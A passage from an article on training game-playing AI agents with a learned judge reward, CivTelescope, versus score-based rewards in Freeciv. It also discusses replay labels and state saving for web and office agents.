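Two mixed rewards, used only in the last phase, were each one of the simpler rewards at the start of a game and gradually switched to CivTelescope around turn 35. The phase columns give the average improvement over three training runs, measured on 45 held-out games from the point where the phase begins. The last column gives the average score in full games after all training.

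| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | 120 turns left | Full-game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Running score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
| CivTelescope | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Running score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| Final score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.35 |

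With 80 turns left, CivTelescope gained 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 for the final score. This is roughly when the judge should help. When Liu and colleagues compared the agent's own games from the same start, 18% to 22% of pairs between turns 30 and 69 were traps, above the 14% at which the judge starts to outperform the score. After turn 70, the share was 10% or less. Traps were also common before turn 30, but the judge's values barely correlated with final scores in those turns (about 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the running score).

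Part of the gain may be catching up, because the agents trained with CivTelescope had improved less in the previous phase. In the third training run, the CivTelescope agent finished the 80-turn phase with 52.4 points, the lowest score of any agent trained with a single reward. If the paper lists its runs in order, this is also the run with CivTelescope's largest gain, 11.6 points. The agent would then have started the phase at about 40.8, about the same as the untrained model's 40.7.

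In full games, the judge gave no clear advantage. The agent trained on the judge alone scored 21.3 and was eliminated in 9.7% of games, compared with 23.2 and 4.2% for the agent trained on the final score. The best mixture scored 23.4, but its lead over both simple rewards was less than 0.2 points, far smaller than the usual variation between training runs. All these agents did much better than the untrained model, which scored 7.4.

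The order of the mixture mattered. Starting with CivTelescope and switching to the final score gained only 1.76 points in the last phase, though this result comes from two training runs instead of three.

A judge can therefore be much better at difficult comparisons without producing a better agent. Traps are a minority of pairs. Across all positions in the agent's own full games, the running score predicted the final score better than CivTelescope did at every stage. At turns 50 to 69, the correlations were 0.78 for the running score and between 0.54 and 0.60 for CivTelescope.

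### What replay needs, and what the bots leave out

Like rollout labels, replay labels require exact saved states, continuations that take little compute, and a trusted final result. Freeciv has all three. Liu and colleagues do not report how much compute the replays took. They had replay results for 2,900 positions in the judge's training data, or about 23,200 replays at eight games per position. Bots played them, so none required a language model. If a web agent needed 20 actions to finish each replay, the same number of replays would take 464,000 model calls.

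Using bots saves money, but the label then measures how well a bot would do from a position, and the agent may play quite differently. For example, a large army might be valuable to a bot that manages it well but nearly useless to an agent that forgets to move it. Labels from the agent's own games partly correct for this, but each is based on a single game.

The final score also measures results only up to a fixed turn. It uses the same formula as the running score, so an investment that would bring its first benefit at turn 130 adds nothing to the final score of a 120-turn game. A developer who cares about later results would need longer replays, and probably different labels.

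### From Freeciv to web and office tasks

Saving the state is already practical in some software. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the whole file system after every turn of a programming agent and can start new attempts from any of these points. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, restored simulated phone and computer environments, including the browser's memory, in about three seconds. Repeating ten actions to reach the same point took 11 to 16 seconds. They warn that two copies may still behave differently if the software depends on outside services.

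Those services are the main obstacle in office work. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, note that a remote service may offer neither snapshots nor an undo function. Their system records how to reverse each supported change, such as by keeping the old values of a database row. This works for a calendar entry but not for an email that somebody has already read. After a permanent change, *WebOperator* (2025), a search method for web agents, discards all earlier states and restarts its search from the current page.

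Where replay is impossible, developers may be able to use outcomes already on record. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes 11,488 pairs of machine-learning ideas drawn from public leaderboards. Each pair was labelled by which idea had scored higher, so the labels required no new experiments. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these labels picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

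An online shop could use its records of returned shoes in a similar way, but each purchase has only one recorded outcome. The shop cannot replay the customer's decision eight times to find out whether the agent chose badly or the customer just changed their mind.
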